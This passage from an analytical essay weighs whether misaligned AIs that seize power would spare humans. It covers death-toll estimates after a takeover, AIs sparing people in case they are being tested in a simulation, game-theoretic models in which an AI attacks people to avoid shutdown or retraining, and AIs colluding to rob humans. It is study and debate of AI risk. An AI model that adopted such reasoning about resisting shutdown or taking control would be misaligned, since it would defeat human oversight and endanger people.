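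*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024), written soon after Yudkowsky's piece, describes the dispute as unresolved, and that still seems right. Soares has given reasons why slight care might not arise, and Christiano has given reasons why it might, but one species is a very small sample and neither could observe a hypercapable AI. The evidence doesn't support near-certainty, in either direction, about how much such an AI would care about humanity.

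### Three outcomes

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different outcomes as one.

| Outcome | What happens to people | What it would require of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone dies | Nothing |
| Survival with loss of control | People live, perhaps in shelters or a reserve, on terms set by the AI | A very small sacrifice of resources, and enough care to make it |
| Survival with most interests met | People keep a habitable Earth, their freedom and a future for their children | Still a small sacrifice, but also care about what people want from their lives |

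Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared very slightly about human survival might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. The bats of Jones Hill Wood similarly got boxes in place of the trees. Keeping people in good health might take few extra resources, but people free to run their own affairs could also build a rival AI. Even a fairly kind AI might therefore forbid AI research while leaving farms, hospitals and local elections alone.

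Computer emulation makes it less clear what counts as death. Greenblatt counts scanning and emulating someone's mind without consent as death, unless the person would accept it on reflection. Many people might count it as death even then, and an estimate of how many would die depends on which view is right.

The objection that sparing humanity would take few resources therefore gives more hope that humans would survive than that they would stay in control. Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, so even the people who survive one in his estimates have effectively no power left. Soares said he was not confidently ruling out a small human future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He had thought little about these outcomes because he cares mainly about the rest of the universe. Another commenter objected that most people care far more about whether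 they and their families will be killed. For those people, a warning that everyone will almost certainly die is misleading if the speaker mainly fears that humanity will lose the rest of the universe.

### The cost during a struggle for control

An AI that had already won could spare people and give up very little, but one that was still fighting could have to give up much more. If sparing people lowered its chance of taking control by one percentage point, it would give up 1 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, which is about 22 million times Earth's share of the sunlight. It would then spare people only if it valued their survival at more than a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain, so valuing it at a billionth would not be enough.

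Greenblatt expects a less powerful AI to cause more deaths, because it would have more trouble securing control without killing people. Other AIs' failed attempts to take control could also kill many people. But mass killing might provoke a stronger response, and an AI might need human allies for a time. He notes that human coups typically kill only a small share of the population. His critics answer that coup leaders want people to rule and countries to trade with, while an AI with enough robots might need neither.

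His estimates in the notes all assume that misaligned AIs have taken over:

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself also assume that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. Altogether, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, so the expected death toll is about half of humanity.

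The figure for industrial expansion is fairly low because Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or from other powerful beings who would reward them for it. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or too busy competing with each other. They might also neglect the task, since people and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their main work.

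These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt has revised his several times. In the discussion of Soares's essay, he first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent. He later lowered this to 20 per cent, and put the chance that it would kill more than half at 40 per cent. After publishing the 2025 notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from 25 to perhaps 35 per cent. In 2023, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

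Others who accept much of the same reasoning are more pessimistic. One reader of the notes gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AIs would have even a small reason to keep people alive. Another commenter expected either few deaths or nearly total extinction, because people would fight back if an AI began to ruin the planet, and would then either stop it or give it a reason to exterminate them. On that view, the expected death toll after a takeover is about 89 per cent of humanity. Almost everyone involved accepts that a secure AI could keep people alive using very little of its resources, so they disagree mostly about the AI's motives and how the struggle would unfold.

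### Sparing people in case it is a test

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if it suspected that someone was testing it. Rolf Nelson proposed a version of this idea on an internet message board in 2007, and Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". Matolcsi (2024) works it out in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

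Suppose some civilisation like ours aligns its AI and spreads through space. It could then run many simulations of societies that are about to build a powerful AI, realistic enough to deceive the AIs inside them. If a simulated AI takes over but permanently commits to leaving people unharmed, the civilisation rewards it with ten real planets. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before committing, the civilisation gives it at most a computer to run on.

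An AI that takes over here would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability it gives to that. By sparing people, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. An AI that only wants as much matter as possible should therefore spare them if

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be more than one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. A larger reward would lower this threshold. No kindness is involved, so the argument could work even if Soares and Yudkowsky are right that the AI wouldn't care about people.

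Soares doubts that anyone would offer such a reward. Successful civilisations might be extremely rare, or might prefer to use their planets for something else. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, history splits into branches. Soares considers the possibility that humanity's success would take 75 coincidences, each with even odds. Only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would then succeed, and the survivors would hardly have enough resources to buy a single star for those who failed. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad. He also argues for counting all the branches that began 200 years ago, since many more of those could have turned out well. In response to the doubt that survivors would be willing to give up planets, he promises to contribute some of his own if he ever has any.

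Another difficulty is that simulators might want different things. Some might reward an AI for preserving people as frozen copies, and others might have no interest in humans. The AI would need to believe there was at least a 9 per cent chance that simulators would reward it for sparing living people, and nobody knows whether a hypercapable AI would reason that way. Even if it did, Matolcsi asks only that people live freely on Earth while the AI takes the rest of the universe.

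A simpler version, which relies on tests by today's developers, is much weaker. In *Distinguishing test from training*, Soares argues that it is hard to keep a superintelligence unsure of something that its makers find obvious. He asks readers to imagine that slow, dim aliens are running a copy of their mind through nested simulations, and to consider how they would recognise the outside world. Matolcsi partly avoids this problem because his simulators are far more capable than the AI they are testing. He also requires the AI to commit itself before it becomes clever enough to tell a simulation from the real world.

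Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes deliberately instilling this suspicion in AI systems through a "simulation theology". He draws on forensic psychology, where he finds that belief in constant monitoring and inevitable consequences reduces antisocial behaviour among psychopaths. A similar belief might restrain an AI that gave people no weight, but only until the AI became convinced that nobody was watching.

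## Whether humans could bargain for their safety

Unlike the bats in the sewer repair comparison, people can offer something in exchange, make promises, and sue someone who breaks an agreement. If a hypercapable AI wanted something that people could supply, it might trade with them for it, even if it didn't care about them.

A common reply to the idea that humans could bargain with AI is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that this reply underestimates ants, which could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chasing pests off crops, and carrying glue to cracks that people can't reach. People could kill the ants and take their crumbs, but they couldn't get most of this work by force.

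Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants to clean a small cafeteria's floor. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and Grace allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the cafeteria floor. The ants could therefore keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

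People cannot bargain with ants because they cannot communicate with them. Nobody can tell the ants what the job is, and the ants may not remember a promise they made five minutes ago. Even a very small shared vocabulary would help. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain.

Humans can't tell ants what they want, but an AI could tell people, so this obstacle to trade would disappear. The AI might have ideas that no human could follow, but Grace points out that a useful deal seldom needs them. People would have less to offer an AI than ants have to offer humans, because ants can do things that humans can't, while AI will probably be able to do everything that humans can. Grace thinks AI might not reach that point until some time after it becomes very powerful, in which case people would still have niche uses for a while.

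A creature with no useful skills can still offer to leave, but the other side will pay no more for this than it would cost to remove the creature or wait for it to go. If a crew may not kill bats and waiting would cost £15,000, it would pay up to £15,000 for the colony to leave tonight. If no law protected the bats and clearing the roost cost £50, a crew indifferent to them would pay at most £50.

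### Trade with a better producer

People could still have work to sell even if an AI were better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others would by doing it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Although Alice is twice as fast, she would lose $500 of legal work by doing the return herself. She saves $200 by hiring Betty, and Betty earns $300.

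Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, apply the same reasoning to an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Any computing time it uses to steer repair robots is time it can't use to find primes. It may do better to hire people to look after its computers and give them something it can produce easily in return, such as the formula for a vaccine.

But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose Alice becomes so fast that her tax return takes 36 seconds. Doing it herself now costs her only $10 in lost earnings, so she will pay Betty at most $10 for an hour's work. Eight hours of this work earns Betty $80. If she needs $100 a day to live, she may still be better off with the work, but she can't survive on it.

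The need for supervision can further reduce the value of human work. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares an AI that hires people to an adult who lets a toddler make dinner with $77 of ingredients. The toddler's help may be worth less than nothing once the adult has waited for it, checked it and cleaned up.

### What happened to working horses

Horses lost their jobs in this way. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, decades after railways took over long-distance haulage, but fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, notes that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but that wage "did not pay for their feed".

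The decline on American farms was steeper. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959) counted almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Tractors were faster, and for some jobs they cut operating costs by up to half. Most of the farms that still worked their animals in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year. About 49 per cent of the horses and mules that left farms in 1956 became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

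In *What About The Horses?*, the economics writer Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons to expect people to do better than horses did. First, engines were about equally superior to horses at every task, whereas an AI might replace a thousand software engineers but be only twice as good as an economist, which leaves people room to specialise. Second, people, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive. Third, people will own the AIs and spend much of the new wealth on things that other people make.

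The first two are good reasons to doubt that human work will become worthless soon after AI overtakes people at most tasks. Tabarrok admits that the argument could fail if robots with human-like intelligence replaced workers without adding much to growth. The third reason would not protect people from the AI in the five premises, because an AI that had overridden human interests would not let people control its earnings.

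In *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in reply to Grace, Soares draws a harsher lesson from the horses. He suggests that people keep cows because they don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful. If people learn to grow good meat in laboratories, the number of cows may collapse. Similarly, an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into "an even better trading partner", or into a drone it wouldn't have to pay.

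Some horses survived because people like them. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* says the American horse population has grown by nearly half since its low point in 1959, and credits the pleasure of riding. But those horses depend on human affection, and an indifferent AI would have no affection for humans.

### Trading and taking

The usual proof that trade benefits both sides compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this with David Ricardo's model, in which England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine. If the terms are bad, Portugal can refuse and make its own cloth. In another version, the dictator of England conquers Portugal and decides what everyone there will produce. Specialising still increases output, but the Portuguese may get none of the gain. Horses were in the same position, since they never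 agreed to work and couldn't leave.

Suppose a person's work is worth $50 a day to an AI, and the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth $80 a day to it. If the AI has to respect property, it will hire the person for $40 a day, but otherwise it will take the land and energy, even though hiring the person would also be profitable.

European settlers in North America had the same choice between trading with people and taking what they had. A participant in the discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI* claimed that Europeans hardly traded with Native Americans, and another called this "wildly mistaken". The second is right, since the fur trade alone was a large business for centuries. But the settlers also took the land, which gives reason to doubt that trade would protect humans from an AI.

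*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* therefore concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have some guarantee of safety, but won't make people without one any safer. Anyone who proposes trade as a way to protect people has to explain why the AI wouldn't take what it wants instead.

### Contracts in place of war

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law gives AIs and people reasons to attack each other. An AI is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, and if it resists, the police and the government will take the owner's side. An AI with goals of its own therefore has a reason to disable people before they disable it, and people who expect this have a reason to act first.

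Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Shutting the AI down or changing its goals counts as a human attack. The payoff numbers are arbitrary, and only their order matters at this stage.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

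If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side would gain by changing only its own choice.

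A treaty against attacking wouldn't solve the problem, because whoever won a war would leave no court to enforce it. Threats of punishment wouldn't work either, because the AI already expects people to shut it down.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans put the AI to work and treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying, while they keep 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AI. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have only 3,999 to share. Giving the AI the 1,000 it could get from war would leave them with 2,999, so they would do better to ignore it. The AI might also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that reduces their payoff so much.

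Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. An AI could then sell people a vaccine for an hour of computing, and a court could enforce the deal because the stakes would be small. In their model, each side gains 3 from every such trade. After 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. The table then becomes:

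| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peaceful trade is now an equilibrium, because neither side gains by attacking a partner that keeps its word. Mutual attack is also still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by offering to trade. Each side therefore needs to believe that the other will choose peace. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein favour granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak, to show that people are willing to give something up in order to cooperate.

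They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but each involves two groups with similar abilities, neither of which could easily replace the other's workers with machines.

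### What the model leaves out

The result depends on both sides being very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and write that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade counts for 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ 0.0006 = 5,000, so trading never beats a successful surprise attack. With one trade a week, that is a discount of about 3 per cent a year.

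A more serious problem is that the gains from trade keep growing while the prize for attacking stays at 5,000, even though an AI that seized humanity's resources could go on using them. Suppose it gains 3 a round by trading with people but could gain 4 a round by using their land and energy itself, and that it would lose 2,000 in winning a war. After 2,000 rounds it would have made up that loss, and each further round would leave it 1 further ahead than if it had kept trading. A long future then favours attack, as *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* also argues. Trade remains the better choice only if people are worth more to the AI as partners than their resources would be without them.

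Salib and Goldstein recognise that human work must stay valuable for their plan to last, and say this could depend on what the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, every worker uses up some of that scarce supply, because people need energy to live. The AI will then do better to take the power stations and let people "starve in the dark". But people don't need advanced computer chips, so an AI that is short of chips and has plenty of energy could pay people in energy for work that would otherwise tie up its chips.

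A very capable AI might relieve an energy shortage by developing fusion power, which would make people easier to support. But it might also build robots that need fewer chips to control, and then it would have less work to offer people. Salib and Goldstein are right that greater capability doesn't automatically make human labour worthless, but their argument gives no reason to expect a shortage of chips, which favours humans, to outlast a shortage of energy.

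### The balance of power that bargaining needs

The proposal is for AIs of what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, which have some chance of defeating humanity but would risk serious losses by trying. People can control a weaker AI without making a deal with it. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way" if the first AI considered for rights could reliably overpower everyone, so granting or withholding rights would make no difference.

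They think an AI could be far more capable than people and still count as moderate, since it might need human workers or fear what people could destroy in a war. People could increase that fear by building a "dead hand" system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI attacked. This would hurt the AI more than it would hurt people, who can live without such chips, but it would also give the AI a strong reason to disable the system before doing anything else.

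An AI could use its new rights to grow rich and leave the moderate range. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would require them to disclose how they use their computing power. AIs would also have no right to copy themselves freely. The new rights would make these rules easier to enforce, because an AI that owns property has something to lose. But the rules would protect people only while courts and regulators could detect and punish violations.

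In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) makes a related case for giving AIs legal freedom. Barnett expects some AIs to have goals that people didn't intend and to seek independence. If they can pursue those goals only by deceiving people or escaping, they have a reason to do so. Legal freedom would let them pursue their goals openly, as people and companies with conflicting interests already do. This could reduce the number of AIs that want to fight, though companies obey the law partly because the state is stronger than they are.

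### Peace among the powerful

Nature has examples of peace between unequal partners. Small cleaner fish swim safely into the mouths of predators and eat the debris from their teeth. The predator presumably spares them because the cleaning is worth more to it than one small meal. This fits the claim on the Effective Altruism Forum that powerful agents with different goals mostly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. The cleaner fish is a better model for people than the bats are, but it is safe only while its service is worth more to the predator than a meal, and a predator that could clean its own teeth would have less reason to spare it.

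In a world with many AIs, each would want laws that protected its property from the others, but those laws might not protect humans. If ten equally strong AIs shared such a system, one that robbed humans alone would have to face the other nine. But all ten could agree to rob humans together and divide the proceeds, leaving only humans to resist. The AIs could still honour their contracts with each other, so they would keep the benefits of law without extending them to people.

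One reason the AIs might not rob humans is that the weakest AI could fear being next, since a group that robs its weakest member once may do so again. That fear would be smaller if the AIs could draw a clear line between themselves and humans, and smaller still if they were copies with the same goal. Salib and Goldstein accept that if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, legal rights might no longer give them a reason to keep people safe.

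### As the gap grows

People's remaining bargaining power depends on how well an AI would expect to do in a war. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. In general, if the AI wins with probability p and the war destroys a share d of all resources, the AI can expect a share of p × (1 − d) from fighting, and people can keep at most the rest by bargaining. Only the first row of the table below uses Salib and Goldstein's figures.

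| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | What the AI expects from war | Most that people could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 5% | 94% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

If an AI and humanity were dividing the solar system, even 0.2 per cent could be plenty for humanity, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The greater difficulty is that the split doesn't stay fixed. An AI that accepts 40 per cent this year may be able to demand 94 per cent in ten years, despite any agreement it has signed. People who foresee this have a reason to attack while they still have a chance of winning, and an AI that expects an attack has a reason to strike first.

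Bargaining could protect people while AIs are strong enough to be dangerous but still need human workers or fear human resistance. That period might last for decades if people keep control of something AIs need, or end quickly if AIs can build their own factories and robots. After that, an agreement would protect people only if another power enforced it, or if the AIs kept it even though people could no longer make them.

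## Whether a more capable mind would respect human interests

Many people, when they first hear the argument about AI, expect that a mind far more capable than ours would also be better at ethics, and so would see that human lives matter. Such an AI might keep a promise that nobody could enforce because it understood that breaking it would be wrong. The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, but that thesis may depend on a narrower idea of intelligence than the rest of the argument does.

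### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for AI risk to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control refers to general intelligence, the broad kind humans have but at a higher level, while the premise about goals refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If the two premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

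Müller and Cannon think the argument fails even if it uses "intelligence" in only one sense. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, and they sometimes change them as a result. Even someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. A system that greatly exceeded people in every mental ability should be able to do the same, so it is not clear that it could have just any goal.

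Now suppose that both premises concern instrumental intelligence. A program that plays superhuman Go has plenty of it but threatens nobody, because it knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can step back that far couldn't also wonder whether some things matter more than winning at Go. They call the line between the thoughts it can have and those it can't "arbitrary".

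The mathematician Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider every claim that people can, including the claim that killing everyone would be bad. But intelligence also makes some beliefs harder to reach, such as the belief that the Moon is made of green cheese. If a Go-playing machine's only standard of "bad" is winning fewer games, then killing everyone would not be bad by that standard if the number of wins stayed the same, and a clever machine would therefore reject the claim that it was.

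Häggström also doubts that an AI would usually change its goal by thinking about it. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its present one is the number of paperclips, so it would nearly always keep the goal it has. It would switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless it did, and promised to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return, because switching would then lead to more paperclips.

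This is a good reply if the AI has a single, clear final goal. Häggström accepts that if an AI would give up making paperclips for something worthier, paperclips were never its final goal. But real systems might be like that AI. A system with several loosely held goals would have to settle conflicts between them, and it might revise them in the process, as people do. Häggström regards this human flexibility as a kind of confusion about what we want, but training could easily produce machines with the same confusion.

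Müller and Cannon are therefore right that a superintelligence might not keep a crude goal, but their argument gives less reason to expect it to replace that goal with concern for people. They compare general intelligence to an army general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. A general can do all of this without questioning whether winning the war is the right goal.

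### Knowing what is right and doing it

A member of the repair crew may believe that it is wrong to kill bats and kill them anyway. Likewise, an AI's moral insight would protect people only if the AI acted on it. Müller and Cannon describe the classic disagreement about whether moral insight motivates action. Immanuel Kant held that greater rationality brings both a better grasp of morality and a stronger motive to follow it. David Hume held that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume is right, an AI could write a faultless essay on why murder is wrong and still have no motive to avoid it.

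Häggström lists three claims that would all have to be true for moral insight to restrain every sufficiently intelligent AI:

1. Moral realism: some things are right or wrong whatever anyone's goals happen to be.
2. Moral cognitivism, in Häggström's sense: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
3. Moral internalism: any such agent that knows what is right will act accordingly.

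He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his reasoning about paperclips fails if it is true. Someone who gave each of the three claims a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the combination 12.5 per cent.

Only internalism connects knowing that an act is wrong with being motivated to avoid it, and many internalists defend a weaker version than Häggström's list requires. They hold that judging an act wrong gives an agent some motive to avoid it, but that other motives may outweigh this one. Under the decision rule, people would then have a small positive weight, and an AI might still sacrifice them for a large enough gain. Internalism also applies only to the AI's own moral judgements. An atheist can know what a church counts as sin without feeling any need to avoid it, and an AI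 could likewise predict what people will call wrong without having any motive to avoid it.

On Hume's view, learning what was right would be enough to motivate an AI that already wanted to do whatever was right. Developers could try to instil that desire, even if intelligence alone would never produce it.

An AI that always did what was right might still be unsafe for people. Bostrom considered the possibility that pleasure is the only thing of value. A perfectly moral AI might then convert all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. As Häggström recounts, Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI would leave the Milky Way to humans and other animals and convert the other hundred billion or so galaxies. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they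 don't endorse this view.

### Where humans might rank

Even an AI with ordinary moral views might think it matters more than people do. The American philosopher Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows us to sacrifice animals whenever others gain more than the animals lose, but forbids us to sacrifice people for anyone's benefit. Nozick thinks this position gives animals too little protection, but many people hold a similar view.

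A 2010 blog summary of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* sets out three kinds of moral status that Nozick distinguishes:

| Status | For whose sake others may sacrifice the being |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's |
| 2 | Only beings of higher status |
| 3 | Beings of the same or higher status |

People usually believe that they may not be sacrificed for any other being, but that animals may be. Nozick asks whether beings from another galaxy could stand above us as we think we stand above animals. If so, we might have an intermediate status, which allows us to be sacrificed for higher beings but not for each other. We would have no way of noticing this until such beings arrived. Both statuses forbid people to sacrifice each other, so our strong conviction that this is wrong doesn't tell us what a higher being may do to us. An AI could adopt human ethics almost unchanged, with utilitarianism for people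 and Kantianism for AIs.

It is less clear what would give an AI higher moral standing than ours. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel suggests three possibilities. An AI might have far more of something that already matters, such as the capacity for pleasure. It might have some valuable capacity that people can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might be impossible to count how many individuals it is. An AI that can split into a hundred copies and merge again may deserve the consideration due to one person, to a hundred, or to some number in between.

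Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being with such an extreme capacity for pleasure that it always gains far more from a sacrifice than its victims lose. If only total happiness counts, everyone should be sacrificed to it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that some digital minds could be utility monsters.

Schwitzgebel answers that we don't rank each other in this way. People don't deserve more consideration for being cleverer or for feeling joy and pain more intensely. There seems to be a threshold above which everyone counts equally. If so, a superhuman AI would be our equal, however far above the threshold it was. Nozick's account of rights may support this. According to Milburn's *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* (2017), Nozick tied rights to the ability to form an overall idea of one's life and live by it. Humans would still have that ability even if an AI had more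 of it.

The threshold helps less with the other two possibilities. An inconceivable capacity might have its own threshold, and every human might fall below it. If each copy of an AI counts as one person, equality becomes a danger, because copies of a single AI would outnumber humanity after doubling 33 times.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, proposes eight principles that a conscious superintelligence might follow, and says no evidence supports them. He is highly confident that it would put its own needs above those of less sentient beings. He has low confidence that it would be more moral because it was more sentient, or that it would favour humans because they made it. He also expects it to treat people well in the hope that its own successors will treat it well. That seems unlikely to be a strong motive, since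 few people seem to have become kinder to animals to earn mercy from a future AI.

### The view that AI should replace people

Some people in the AI industry accept that machines may replace humanity and don't regard it as a disaster. The best-known example is Google co-founder Larry Page, though his view comes from other people's accounts. Elon Musk feared that machines would replace people, and Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* dates their quarrel to Musk's birthday party in 2013, while IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* dates it to his 2015 party. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* adds that Page is said to have called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

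Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk's statement to mean that AI should replace humanity.

The news site Vox uses "AI successionists" for people who think that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that even aligning it with human values is wrong. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label hides a more common ambition in Silicon Valley to replace ordinary humans with technologically transformed versions of people. Successionists can accept all five premises of the argument about AI and deny only that the outcome would be bad. Successionists who build AI also make the third premise more likely to be true,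 since they have little reason to train it to give people any weight.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence one day. But they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to leave the universe empty. They think it might not be conscious, and that even a conscious AI probably wouldn't want to fill the galaxies with flourishing minds. In a parable by Soares, an AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches.

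That reply depends on a forecast about what AIs would value, and a successionist who expects happy, conscious machines will reject it. Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't depend on the forecast, which is that killing everyone would be a terrible wrong in itself. Page's supporters would have to explain why a worthy successor would need to kill its predecessors. Children normally take over from their parents without killing them, and a civilisation spread across many galaxies would have room to leave Earth alone.

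### What the comparison with animals can support

People cite humans' treatment of animals in this debate to illustrate indifference, to predict what AI will do, or to accuse humans of inconsistency. These uses need different evidence, but articles often shift between them.

Rise for Animals describes a news anchor who told Soares that she doesn't hate ants but puts down poison when she finds one in her kitchen. One believable case like this or the sewer story is enough to make indifference vivid, even though people sometimes go to great expense to protect bats.

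Predicting an AI's behaviour from human behaviour requires some link between the two. Rise for Animals suggests that AI learns from human writing, in which people excuse their use of animals by pointing to the animals' lower intelligence, and that it could apply the same rule to us. This could happen, but the same writing includes wildlife laws, arguments for vegetarianism and many statements that human life is precious. An AI that simply copied common human attitudes would put humans first. To become a threat in this way, it would have to infer a general rule that more intelligent beings may use less intelligent ones, put itself at the top, and ignore the passages that make an exception for people.

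The group's worst case is a world in which AIs farm humans. That would require human bodies to supply something an AI couldn't get more easily from machines. Facts about slaughterhouses alone can't support or undermine such predictions, but evidence about trained AI systems could.

*Accusing humans of inconsistency.* Nozick imagines someone who enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in front of the only place to do it. The swing would smash the cow's skull as a side effect. The person could touch their toes instead, but would enjoy that less. Nozick asks whether the extra enjoyment justifies killing the cow, and whether any principle could forbid this but allow killing animals for the extra pleasure of eating meat. He thinks Americans shouldn't eat animals.

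He also points out a weakness in arguments of this kind. They show that two views conflict, but not which one to give up. A meat-eater who can't find a difference might stop eating meat, or might decide that it is fine to swing the bat. Someone who hopes for mercy from AI faces the same choice and could conclude that it is acceptable for an AI to sacrifice people. Even if the accusation is fair, it doesn't make an AI any more likely to harm people. An indifferent AI wouldn't be punishing anyone, though it can feel as if people who mistreat animals would deserve what they got.

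### Humans as designers

The most important difference between an AI and the repair crew is that people decide whether to build the AI, what to train it on and which behaviour to reward. They can also retrain or delete it while it is still weak. Bats had no say in what our ancestors came to want, and they couldn't test early versions of us and correct the ones that ignored bats.

Today's leading AI systems learn largely by predicting human writing, much of which is about what people want, fear and owe each other, so they start with far more knowledge of human interests than any repair crew has of bats. Developers then reward considerate behaviour. They can do this without a complete theory of ethics, just as parents can raise a kind child without one.

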